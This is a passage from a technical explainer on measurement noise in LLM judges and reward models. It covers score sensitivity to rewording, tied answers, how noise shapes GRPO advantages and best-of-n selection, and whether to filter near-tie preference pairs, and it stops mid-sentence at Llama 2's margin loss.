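In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how wording affects scores. They prepared 55 versions of each of 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. Some versions discussed the travelers in a different order or moved a paragraph. Others paraphrased the text or changed only its formatting. The itinerary, the prices and how well the plan met each traveler's wishes stayed the same. Three LLM judges scored every version from 1 to 10 at temperature zero, and scored the original text five times for comparison.

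For medium and good plans with eight travelers, the variance across versions was 1.10 and the variance across exact repeats was 0.42, a ratio of 2.6. The judges differed widely. The figures below are averages over the medium and good plans, and the smallest detectable differences are calculated from the variances.

| Judge | Variance, repeats | Variance, rewordings | Smallest detectable difference, repeats | Smallest detectable difference, rewordings |
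|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.22 | 0.46 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.00 | 1.57 | 0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.90 | 1.27 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Gemini's scores for two of these plans would have to differ by 3.5 points on a ten-point scale before wording became an unlikely explanation. Re-scoring the same plans with Gemini would not reveal any of this error.

Gemini also accounts for much of the overall ratio. For the other two judges together, rewording produced only about 1.5 times as much variance as repetition. Each judge scored each version once, so the variance across versions includes random variation between calls. This random variation could explain all of the variance across versions in DeepSeek's scores of medium plans, where rewording and repetition produced nearly equal variances (1.32 and 1.31).

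Zheng and colleagues took one plan, for a weekend trip by a photographer, a person with limited mobility and a person with a tight schedule, and changed only the order in which it discussed the three. This moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to as high as 5.5. DeepSeek's scores for five orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3, though some of that range must be chance. Like errors from human raters' sensitivity to wording, these errors don't cancel when one reward is subtracted from another, and they can give a GRPO advantage the wrong sign.

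Trained reward models are also sensitive to wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to the pairs in the original RewardBench and checked whether ten leading reward models still preferred the right response. They compared rankings rather than scores because some changes might justify a lower score. For example, putting responses in quotation marks arguably makes their style worse, but it affects both responses in a pair equally.

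Some of the errors came mostly from formatting. In RewardBench's math problems, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Paraphrasing had a smaller effect, lowering the accuracy of a reward model they trained themselves by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of prompt.

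These losses understate how much the scores moved. A pair that changes from wrong to right offsets one that changes from right to wrong. A paraphrase also reverses a pair only if it shifts the gap between the two scores by more than the gap's original size, so scores can move a long way without changing the order. Two good responses usually start with a smaller gap than a good one and a bad one, so a smaller shift can reverse them.

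Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing the reward model during training for scoring paraphrases differently. On chat prompts, the average accuracy loss across all the changes shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, but accuracy on the original pairs also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%.

### Different answers that are equally correct

A computer can establish that two short programs are equally correct by running both on every permitted input. Usami and colleagues built 96 tasks that can be checked this way. All three judges they tested passed both tests: calling equivalent programs ties and picking a working program over a faulty one.

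Those passes depended on what else the judge saw. On 32 of the tasks, Usami and colleagues added a third, faulty program and told the judge to compare only the first two. Under a neutral instruction, the judge Qwen3.8 called every equivalent pair a tie without the third program and 86% of them a tie with it. The addition made no difference to gpt-oss.

Ordinary questions can have several correct answers too. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, use the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Several players won a title that year, and naming any of them answers the question. A reward model called ArmoRM gave eight possible answers these scores:

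| Answer | Correct | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | no | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | no | 0.031 |

Viswanathan and colleagues judge such scores by two measures. Both depend on a tolerance, which is the largest score gap that still counts as a tie. *Discriminative ability* is the share of pairs of unequal quality in which the better response outscores the worse one by more than the tolerance. *Specificity* is the share of pairs of equal quality in which the scores differ by no more than the tolerance.

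Six correct and two incorrect answers form 12 unequal pairs. They also form 16 equal pairs, 15 between correct answers and one between the incorrect ones. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM separates 7 of the 12 unequal pairs in the right direction and treats 3 of the 16 equal pairs as ties. Other tolerances improve one measure at the expense of the other:

| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
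|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.008 | 58% | 19% |
| 0.020 | 33% | 50% |

The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* contains many prompts with several correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues used it to test four leading reward models, setting the tolerance for each prompt at a tenth of the spread of its scores. The last column gives results on the benchmark's own test, which a model passes if the lowest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one by more than the range of scores among the correct answers.

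| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Passed the benchmark's margin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 20.6% |

Skywork V1 almost always scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, but in 58% of pairs of equally good answers, it leaves a gap of more than a tenth of the whole spread. *RewardBench 2* includes the margin test because, in RLHF, the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards less variety among them. By that standard, Skywork V1 fails on about half of the prompts.

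The specificity figures may be somewhat too low, because they also count all the incorrect answers to a prompt as equal. Some wrong answers are worse than others, and a reward model that correctly gave the worse ones lower scores would have lower measured specificity.

### How a perfect ranking can contain false gaps

High discriminative ability doesn't rule out low specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues prove this with a simple model in which quality comes in whole steps, each worth *s* points of reward. If *u* is a response's quality level, its reward is

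$$r = s\,u + d + \eta$$

where *d* is a constant and η is an error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*s*/2 and *s*/2. Two such errors differ by less than *s*, so they can't outweigh even one step of quality. The reward model therefore ranks every unequal pair correctly.

For two equal responses, *u* and *d* cancel, and the gap is simply the difference between the two errors. Measured in units of *s*, the possible combinations of two errors fill a square with sides of length 1. The gap exceeds a tolerance of ε only in two opposite corners of the square. Each corner is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − ε, and together they have an area of (1 − ε)². This is the probability of a false gap, so

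$$\text{specificity} = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$$

If the responses are one step apart, the better one fails to lead by more than ε only when the worse one's error is higher by at least 1 − ε. That happens in a single corner, a triangle with two sides of length ε:

$$\text{discriminative ability} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

| Tolerance, in steps of quality | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
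|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 99.5% | 19% |
| 0.24 | 97% | 42% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% |
| 0.78 | 70% | 95% |

With no tolerance, the reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly but also gives different scores to the two responses in every equal pair. Those scores differ by a third of a step on average. The third row resembles the results on the Ties prompts, where the four models had specificities of 35% to 45% and discriminative abilities of 93% to 99%. In the last row, the tolerance is 0.78 steps, which is the smallest detectable difference because error alone exceeds it 5% of the time. A developer who used it as a cutoff would treat 30% of real one-step differences as ties.

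In the model, a gap below 0.10 occurs in 19% of equal pairs but in only 0.5% of pairs one step apart. If both kinds of pair are equally common, 38 of every 39 such gaps come from equal pairs. So a very small gap is good evidence that two responses are equal, even when the reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly.

The result also holds when the errors have no strict limits. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of a step, the reward model ranks 99.8% of one-step pairs correctly, but with a tolerance of 0.10 its specificity is only 22%.

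Viswanathan and colleagues treat η as a fixed property of each response, so a language model can learn to write responses with a high η.

### Who decides that two responses are equal?

The proof assumes that quality comes in steps. If it varied continuously, two different responses would almost never be exactly equal, leaving no pairs on which to measure specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people can perceive only a limited number of differences, which seems reasonable for factual questions but less so for essays or poems.

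They also argue that raters should, on average, like equally useful answers equally well, and that any difference comes from personal context, interpretation or bias. But someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner might reasonably prefer a singles champion, because singles champions are more familiar. ArmoRM gave its two highest scores to the singles champions. If 60% of all acceptable raters shared that preference, the true reward gap would be 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a reward model that reproduced it would be correct.

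A preference like this can justify only a small gap. Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3, Strýcová −1.7 and Farah −19.3, although all three won a title. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between Djokovic and Strýcová implies that 60% of raters would choose Djokovic, which is believable, but the gap between Djokovic and Farah implies odds of about 66 million to one in Djokovic's favor. Skywork V1 also scored Farah below Jack Sock, an incorrect answer, at −18.8.

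Reworded responses may also differ in quality. Zheng and colleagues assume that a person would give all 55 versions of a plan the same score, but they don't report checking this with people. A reader might well find a plan clearer when it explains early on whose wishes it fails to meet. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of their automatic paraphrases by hand. Usami and colleagues accept that style can be part of what a user wants, in which case a stable preference for one wording is not an error. Even when two programs produce identical output, one can be easier to read than the other.

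Usami and colleagues also had 51 pairs of different answers that might have been equally good. They drew no conclusions from these pairs because no person had confirmed that the answers were equal in quality, and they recommend that anyone who checks this not see the judges' verdicts first.

It takes about 385 votes on a pair to confirm that raters are within five percentage points of an even split, as many as it takes to confirm a 55% preference. Anand's method of comparing batches of answers from the same system avoids this problem, but it doesn't work for single responses, because two answers from the same system can differ in quality.

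A developer can instead start with changes that hardly anyone would consider improvements. When Zheng and colleagues changed only spacing, bullet style and emphasis in the plans for eight travelers, the variance of the scores was 0.52, which corresponds to a smallest detectable difference of 2.0 points on the ten-point scale. That difference includes chance variation between calls but almost no real preference, so it is a reasonable lower limit for the noise floor of those judges on those plans. Reversing the order in which the plan explained causes and effects raised the smallest detectable difference to 2.7 points, but some of that increase may reflect differences that a careful reader would also notice.

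## How noisy differences affect policy updates

GRPO updates the policy even when the reward difference between responses is below the noise floor. In the group of four responses that scored 2.9 to 3.4, a difference of a tenth of a point was enough to make one response more likely and another less likely. The damage depends on how often such updates push the policy in the wrong direction and whether these errors cancel out over a training run.

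### How often the advantage has the wrong sign

Zheng and colleagues derive the chance that GRPO pushes a response in the right direction. Suppose a response's true score is Δ above the true average of its group of *G* responses. Its observed distance from the group average is then

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta + (\xi - \bar{\xi})$$

where ξ is the error in its own score and ξ̄ is the average of all *G* errors. The response's own error makes up one *G*-th of that average, so subtracting the average removes a little of the noise. What remains is the response's own error with a weight of 1 − 1/*G* and the other *G* − 1 errors with a weight of −1/*G* each. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the remainder is

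$$\sigma^2\left[\left(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\right)^2 + \tfrac{G-1}{G^2}\right] = \sigma^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

The sign is right unless this remainder outweighs Δ in the opposite direction. For a response whose true score is one standard deviation from the group average, Δ/σ is the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the errors are normal, the chance of a correct sign is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{G}{G-1}\cdot\text{SNR}}\right)$$

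where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues call this figure optimistic, because most responses lie closer to the average than one standard deviation. The table adds a response that lies very close to it, and the average over all responses if true scores are normal, which is ½ + arctan(√SNR)/π for any group size.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Reliability | Correct sign, 1 SD from the average | Correct sign, 0.1 SD from the average | Correct sign, all responses |
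|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 70% | 52% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 86% | 54% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 98% | 58% | 85% |

*Groups of eight responses.*

In the invented example with one rater, the true variance was 0.50 and the error variance was 0.80, so 71% of advantages would have the right sign. Once the language model improves and the true variance drops to 0.05, only 58% would.

Counting wrong signs overstates the harm, because they occur mostly among small advantages. If each advantage is weighted by its size, the share that has the correct sign is (1 + √reliability)/2, which gives 72%, 85% and 95% for the three rows of the table.

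### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO can also turn a tiny reward difference into a large update, because it divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight responses get the same score and the eighth scores higher by δ. The eighth is 7δ/8 above the average and the others are δ/8 below it. The standard deviation, with the sum of squares divided by seven, is δ/√8. Dividing by it cancels δ and gives advantages of 2.47 and −0.35, so a lead of a hundredth of a point produces the same update as a lead of two points. The advantages shrink noticeably only when δ is about as small as the constant that prevents division by zero, often 0.0001.

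*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalizing the rewards in a group of two responses preserves only the sign of the gap. In larger groups, normalization also preserves the relative distances between responses. But in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that the squared advantages of a group of *G* responses always add up to *G* − 1 if the scores differ at all. Eight equally good responses with slightly different scores therefore get as much total weight as eight that range from useless to excellent. If the algorithm instead divided every group by one standard deviation for the whole batch, a group's weight would be proportional to the variance of its rewards.

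Li and colleagues ran into this problem when training language models to recommend films. They rewarded each title by the share of people who had suggested it in reply to a request. If 40 people replied and one of them named a title that only one of the model's lists contained, that single vote got the same advantage as a title all 40 had named. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but the reward was stable on another model once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. Dividing by the group's standard deviation slightly improved results on the smallest model, so the worst case isn't typical.

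A large error in one score can also outweigh the correct differences among the others. Suppose the judge mistakenly scores the last of the four responses 8.4 instead of 3.4.

| Response | Score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | −1.39 | 2.9 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 3.1 | −0.28 | 3.1 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 3.2 | +0.28 | 3.2 | −0.52 |
| 4 | 3.4 | +1.39 | 8.4 | +1.73 |

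Response 3 now has a negative advantage, and the faulty score has made the advantages of the first three responses nearly equal. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage can exceed √(*G* − 1) when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squares by *G*. This limit is 1.73 for the four responses here and 2.65 for eight, so the faulty response's advantage doesn't show how extreme its score is.

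### Noise in the whole update

An update combines many responses. For each one there is a direction *s* in which the model's parameters must move to make that response more likely, and the algorithm averages these directions after multiplying each by its advantage. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of reinforcement learning for agents that act over several turns, prove a lower limit on the noise in this average when the advantages are normalized:

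$$\text{mean squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{RV}}\cdot E\|s\|^2$$

*K* is the number of responses to the prompt, σ² is the error variance of a reward, and RV is the observed variance of the rewards for that prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that the noise is inversely proportional to the reward variance. However, the observed variance includes the errors, so it cannot be smaller than σ², and σ²/RV is one minus the reliability. In the invented example, the ratio rises from 0.62 to 0.94 when the language model improves, so the noise limit is only about one and a half times as high.

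The loss of signal matters more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the scores had no error, the squared length of the update, on the same scale, would be at most the reliability times *E*‖*s*‖². Dividing this by the noise limit shows that the update's signal-to-noise ratio is at most *K* times that of the scores. With eight responses, this upper bound falls from 5 to 0.5 as the true variance drops from 0.50 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues' published bound is looser because it uses the observed variance, so its square never falls below *K*, even if the rewards are pure error.

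Normalization multiplies the signal and noise for a single prompt by the same number, so it does not change their ratio. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) notes that normalization preserves the direction of one group's update but changes the relative weights of different groups. This reweighting causes the harm, because a prompt to which the model now always responds well keeps its full weight even though the model has little left to learn from it and its scores differ mainly by error.

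### When a reward is only right or wrong

Restricting rewards to 0 and 1 limits the reweighting. Li and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of eight such rewards is between 0.354 and 0.535 unless all eight are equal, so one group's amplification can be at most about 1.5 times another's.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze what errors do in this case. They define *J* as the share of correct answers that a checker passes minus the share of incorrect answers that it passes. On average, a correct answer's advantage exceeds an incorrect one's by *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their model, training eventually eliminates incorrect answers if *J* is positive and correct answers if it is negative. A checker that passes 60% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones is therefore good enough in the long run. When they corrupted the rewards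 of a small model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose if *J* was positive and fell if it was negative, as predicted.

Learning can still become much slower if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers. The share of incorrect answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, rather than to the square of that number as it would with a perfect checker. Reducing the share from 1% to 0.1% with these false rejections takes ten times as many steps in total, instead of about three times as many.

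In the analysis, every incorrect answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a checker passes 90% of correct answers and always passes one particular mistake. *J* may be positive at first because that mistake is rare, but it earns the highest average reward, so training will make it common.

### The argument against a noise threshold

If errors are random, a developer may not need a threshold at all. Without the division by the standard deviation, the update for one prompt is

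$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar{r})\,s_i$$

The policy update is linear in the rewards. If each reward is a true score plus an error, the update is the sum of one part computed from the true scores and another computed from the errors. If the errors average zero for every response, the second part also averages zero, so the expected update is the same as with error-free scores. A rule that discards small reward differences removes part of this expected update.

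Subtracting the group average is harmless here because it leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. It only shrinks the update, to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight, because each response's own score is part of the average. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise attributes the change in the training objective to how the standard deviation is treated, not to subtracting the average.

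The argument works because a language model learns from many prompts at once. In the invented example, detecting a true gap of 0.1 between two particular responses took about 615 raters. But suppose that stating the answer first improves a response by 0.1 on any prompt, and that one rater per prompt judges a response that does this and one that doesn't. One rater is far too few to detect a 0.1 difference in any single pair, but about 1,000 prompts can reveal the effect. The number is higher than 615 because the other true differences between the responses also have to average out.

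The same reasoning applies to successive updates. Wang and colleagues show that when updates are pure noise, the expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Under a consistent push, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the noise in one step is ten times as large as the push, both will have moved the model equally far after 100 steps, and the push will have moved it ten times as far as the noise after 10,000. The noise still does harm because it moves the model in directions that nobody chose.

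Li and colleagues' recommendation data offer a rough test of how noise affects training. On average, 5.3 people had replied to each Reddit request, mostly with different titles. The standard method scored the model's lists against one reply drawn at random, and the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. The researchers' new method instead rewarded any title that at least one person had suggested. It needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the score that the standard method reached after 2,000. When both methods ran until neither improved, the standard method matched the new one on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and finished 0.8 percentage points behind on the 4-billion one. So the noise mainly slowed training, though the test is imperfect because both methods normalized by group and the new one also sampled requests differently.

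### Errors that don't average out

The argument fails with normalization because the divisor contains the errors, which makes the update nonlinear in the rewards. Suppose response A always scores 3.0. Response B is slightly better, averaging 3.1, but it scores 2.9 four times out of five and 3.9 the fifth time. Without normalization, B's advantage in a group of two averages +0.05. With normalization, only the sign of the advantage matters, so B gets −1 four times and +1 once, an average of −0.6. Training would favor the worse response even though the errors average zero.

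Larger groups reduce this bias. With four copies of each response in a group of eight, B's average advantage is still −0.22, but in a very large group it is +0.17. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, for conversations of several turns, GRPO's expected direction approaches the unnormalized one as the group grows, with a discrepancy proportional to 1/*G*. In a group of two, the average sign is right if the errors are symmetric, as normal errors are. But for a true gap of 0.1 and the invented rater, 94% of the push cancels out. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that variants that omit the division, such as Dr. GRPO, avoid the bias.

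Averaging does not remove systematic error, even when the update is linear, because the expected update contains that error in full. Zheng and colleagues point out that averaging many calls to a judge converges on that judge's scoring rule, which may not be the one the developer intended. If a reward model adds 0.3 points for length and stating the answer first is worth 0.1, a thousand prompts will reveal both effects, and training will push the policy toward length three times as strongly as toward stating the answer first.

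Systematic errors in a reward model are more dangerous when they correlate with something the language model can learn to produce, such as length, a confident tone or a particular format, because these errors accumulate across responses. A reward model may also overrate one response because of an odd phrase that never occurs again. That error would recur if the developer scored the same response again, but over many different responses such errors average out like random ones.

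The argument also holds only if the errors are new each time. A developer who stores 5,000 scores and trains on them for ten passes repeats the same 5,000 errors in every pass instead of drawing 50,000 new ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method. Averaging over everyone who replied removes the randomness of drawing a single reply, but those people are a sample, and with a fixed dataset every reward shares the resulting error. Likewise, all of a reward model's scores share the error that comes from training it on a finite set of labels.

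### Picking the highest of many scores

Best-of-*n* selection is also nonlinear. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have a reliability of 0.4, Kelley's formula estimates its true score at only 0.71 observed standard deviations above the mean.

| Responses | Observed lead of the best over the mean | True lead | Part due to error |
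|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.94 | 1.41 |

*In standard deviations of the observed scores, at a reliability of 0.4.*

When the scores have a reliability of 0.4, selecting responses by score achieves 63% of the improvement a perfect judge would achieve, because that share is the square root of the reliability. But a developer who reports the scores of the selected responses will overstate the true improvement by a factor of 2.5.

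The top-scoring response of 16 leads the runner-up by 0.48 standard deviations on average, and with a lead of that size it is truly better about 61% of the time. The smallest detectable difference is 2.15 standard deviations. If a developer treated every response within 2.15 of the top score as tied, about ten of the 16 would usually qualify. Picking one of them at random would give a true lead of only about 0.24 over the average response, which loses two thirds of the benefit of picking the top scorer.

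These figures depend on the errors being normally distributed. If a judge gives one response in 100 a far too high score because of some fault, a group of 16 contains at least one such response 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. Generating more responses then makes it more likely that the top-scoring response is one the judge scored wrongly.

### Slow learning from small differences

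Removing small gaps seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' theorem that low reward variance slows learning even when the ranking is perfect. A second theorem of theirs covers a simplified language model with a separate adjustable parameter for every response. It shows that for any starting point, improvement takes arbitrarily long with some perfectly accurate reward model and is fast with some almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model is slow because it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the language model is likely to write, while the inaccurate one gets most of the order wrong but scores one good response far above the rest. In best-of-*n* selection, however, a perfect ranking is always optimal.

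Razin and colleagues also tested this by training Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and treating ArmoRM's scores as the true quality. Five reward models trained on different data mixtures ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's responses correctly. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were squeezed together, so their variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. True quality rose more slowly when Pythia was trained with the sixth model than with less accurate ones.

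Across all the rewards tested, including ArmoRM itself, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These correlations come from only seven rewards. The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, true quality stopped rising sooner and could fall.

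If a reward model ranks 66% of pairs correctly, and its scores and the true scores are both roughly normal, the correlation between them is about 0.48. Less than a quarter of the variance in the model's scores then reflects true quality, but a signal this weak can still be useful for training a policy.

Whether to ignore small reward gaps depends on how small they are. The variance of the rewards is half the average squared gap between two random responses, so small gaps contribute very little to it. Ignoring every gap below half a standard deviation of the gaps would affect 38% of pairs and remove 3% of the variance. Ignoring every gap below the smallest detectable difference, at a reliability of 0.4, would affect 87% of pairs and remove 49%. The first rule would hardly slow learning, but the second could remove enough variance to cause the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe.

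Low variance also has two possible causes, and stretching the scores, as GRPO does, helps with only one of them. Stretching speeds up learning with no drawback when the reward model has squeezed real differences into a narrow range, but it amplifies errors when the responses are equally good. The variance is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring reliability, which is high in the first case and low in the second.

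### Hard thresholds and shrinkage

A 95% rule suits claims such as a company's announcement that its new model writes better summaries, because a false announcement does harm and the company can gather more data first. A learner that must choose between two responses can't wait. If it follows a signal that is right 60% of the time over 1,000 pairs of equal importance, it moves towards the better response 600 times and away from it 400 times. Choosing at random would give 500 of each, so the weak signal is better, provided its errors are random. If most of the 400 mistakes favor responses with the same flaw, the learner will acquire that flaw.

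A training algorithm can also skip a pair instead of choosing a winner. We can compare the possible rules by calculating how many pairs each one needs to reach the same ratio of progress to noise in the total update. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, independent errors and a reliability of 0.4.

| Treatment of gaps | Share of pairs that count | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use every gap at its measured size | 100% | 1.00 |
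| Drop gaps below half a standard deviation | 62% | 1.03 |
| Use only the sign of each gap | 100% | 1.57 |
| Drop gaps below the smallest detectable difference | 13% | 1.95 |

The 95% threshold nearly doubles the number of pairs that a developer has to generate and score. It may save money if scoring is cheap and updating the model is expensive, because each pair that is kept contributes about four times as much as an average one. Dropping only the smallest gaps adds almost nothing to the cost. When a hard threshold removes whole prompts, the remaining updates are generally a biased estimate of the update for all prompts, as Wang and colleagues note. For example, the model will learn little about poems if they tend to produce small gaps.

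The alternative is to shrink each gap by multiplying it by its reliability, as in Kelley's formula. If all gaps are equally reliable, this only makes every step smaller, as a lower learning rate would. With GRPO it would have no effect, because a constant factor cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Shrinkage helps when reliability varies, and with GRPO the developer has to apply it to the advantages after the division.

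Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common and have the same observed spread of scores but different reliabilities. The numbers are how many pairs each method needs relative to shrinkage.

| Reliabilities | Shrink by reliability | Weight both kinds equally | Drop the less reliable kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

Dropping prompts works almost as well as shrinkage when their scores are nearly all error. When the less reliable scores still contain some signal, dropping those prompts is worse than making no adjustment. Shrinkage is never worse than either, but it requires an estimate of how reliable the scores are, and a single group of eight responses is far too small to provide one. A developer would have to pool many similar prompts and update the estimate as the language model improves.

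The estimate must also include disagreement between judges, which for Anand's MT-Bench data lowers the shrinkage factor from 0.86 to about 0.45.

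## Experiments on near-ties in reward model training

Policy training depends on the reward gaps that the reward model learns from raters' labels. Many of those labels are for pairs of responses that raters could barely tell apart. A developer can discard these near-ties, give them less weight, or let raters mark two responses as equal.

### One label and many labels

Suppose that 55% of raters prefer A to B and 95% prefer C to D. If a single rater judges each pair and picks A and C, the two labels look the same, and the plain Bradley–Terry loss treats them the same:

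$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(d)$$

Here *d* is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. This loss keeps falling as *d* grows, so no gap is ever large enough. With many labels on the first pair, the average loss is

$$-0.55 \log \sigma(d) - 0.45 \log \sigma(-d)$$

where *d* is now A's score minus B's. It is lowest at log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, which is the correct gap. For the other pair, the lowest point is at 2.94.

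When A and B have equal scores, each vote pushes the gap towards the rater's choice with a strength of 0.5, but the average push is only 0.05 towards A. If the network must use the same features to score many similar pairs, most of the opposing pushes cancel and the 0.05 remains. But a large network that sees each pair several times can memorize it and learn a large gap in favor of whichever response its only rater chose. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for more than one pass through its 6,766 training pairs overfitted the reward model and drastically raised its loss on held-out pairs.

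More labels on every pair would solve the problem, but confirming a 55% preference takes about 385 votes.

### Discarding near-ties

Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 partly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that for this stage Meta kept only pairs in which the chosen response was labeled "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses.

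Wang and colleagues also discarded near-ties. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, so they could not vote for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar votes, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% of pairs that rounded to zero, such as a pair with votes of −1, −1 and 1.

This procedure fails to remove many pairs on which annotators are only guessing. If five annotators each guess either −1 or 1, at least three must agree, so the pair always enters the data as a unanimous slight preference. With three annotators, all three agree a quarter of the time. Filtering raised a weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88, but part of that rise is automatic because the researchers kept the votes that agreed.

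Labels on near-ties can also contain systematic error. Annotators had instructions to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, which could teach a reward model to favor brevity. They also rated the second response slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first slightly better in 14.8%. Position may explain this difference, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

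Wang and colleagues did not train a reward model with the excluded 22% of pairs restored. They did restore another 10% of pairs, on which even the three most similar votes were more than two points apart, and accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. Raters disagreed strongly on those pairs rather than having weak preferences, so the result is only weak evidence about near-ties.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested the effect of removing pairs with small reward gaps. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and used it to measure the gap in every training pair. They then trained new reward models on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest gaps, and others on random subsets of the same size for comparison. Finally, they trained three language models against these rewards,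 and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the best win rate for each method, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

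Each win rate comes from 512 responses and has a standard error of about two points. Picking the best of several subsets inflates the win rates of both methods, but filtering beat a random subset of equal size at nearly every share of the data kept. The benefit declined when less than about half the data remained. Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learned too simple a preference.

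The reward models ranked nearly the same number of test pairs correctly. Filtering raised what the paper calls calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the model assigns to the chosen response. However, if a model ranks most pairs correctly, simply scaling up all its scores can raise this average, so a higher value doesn't show that the probabilities are right.

The paper's theoretical argument is also weaker than its experiments. It compares the loss from one label with the loss from the true split. If a share *p* of raters prefers the chosen response, the squared difference for one pair is

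$$(1-p)^2 d^2$$

Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that pairs with a high *p* are best. But in their model *p* is σ(*d*), so the factors depend on each other. Their product is zero for an exact tie, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then falls. This measure makes near-ties look like some of the safest pairs because it compares the values of the two losses, but training depends on their slopes. At a gap of zero the values are equal, yet a single label produces a gradient of size 0.5, while the true split of a 55–45 pair would produce one of 0.05.

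### Weighting pairs by strength of preference

A developer who knows how strongly raters preferred a response can keep every pair and adjust the loss. Meta's margin loss for Llama 2, from 2023, subtracts a margin *m* from the gap:

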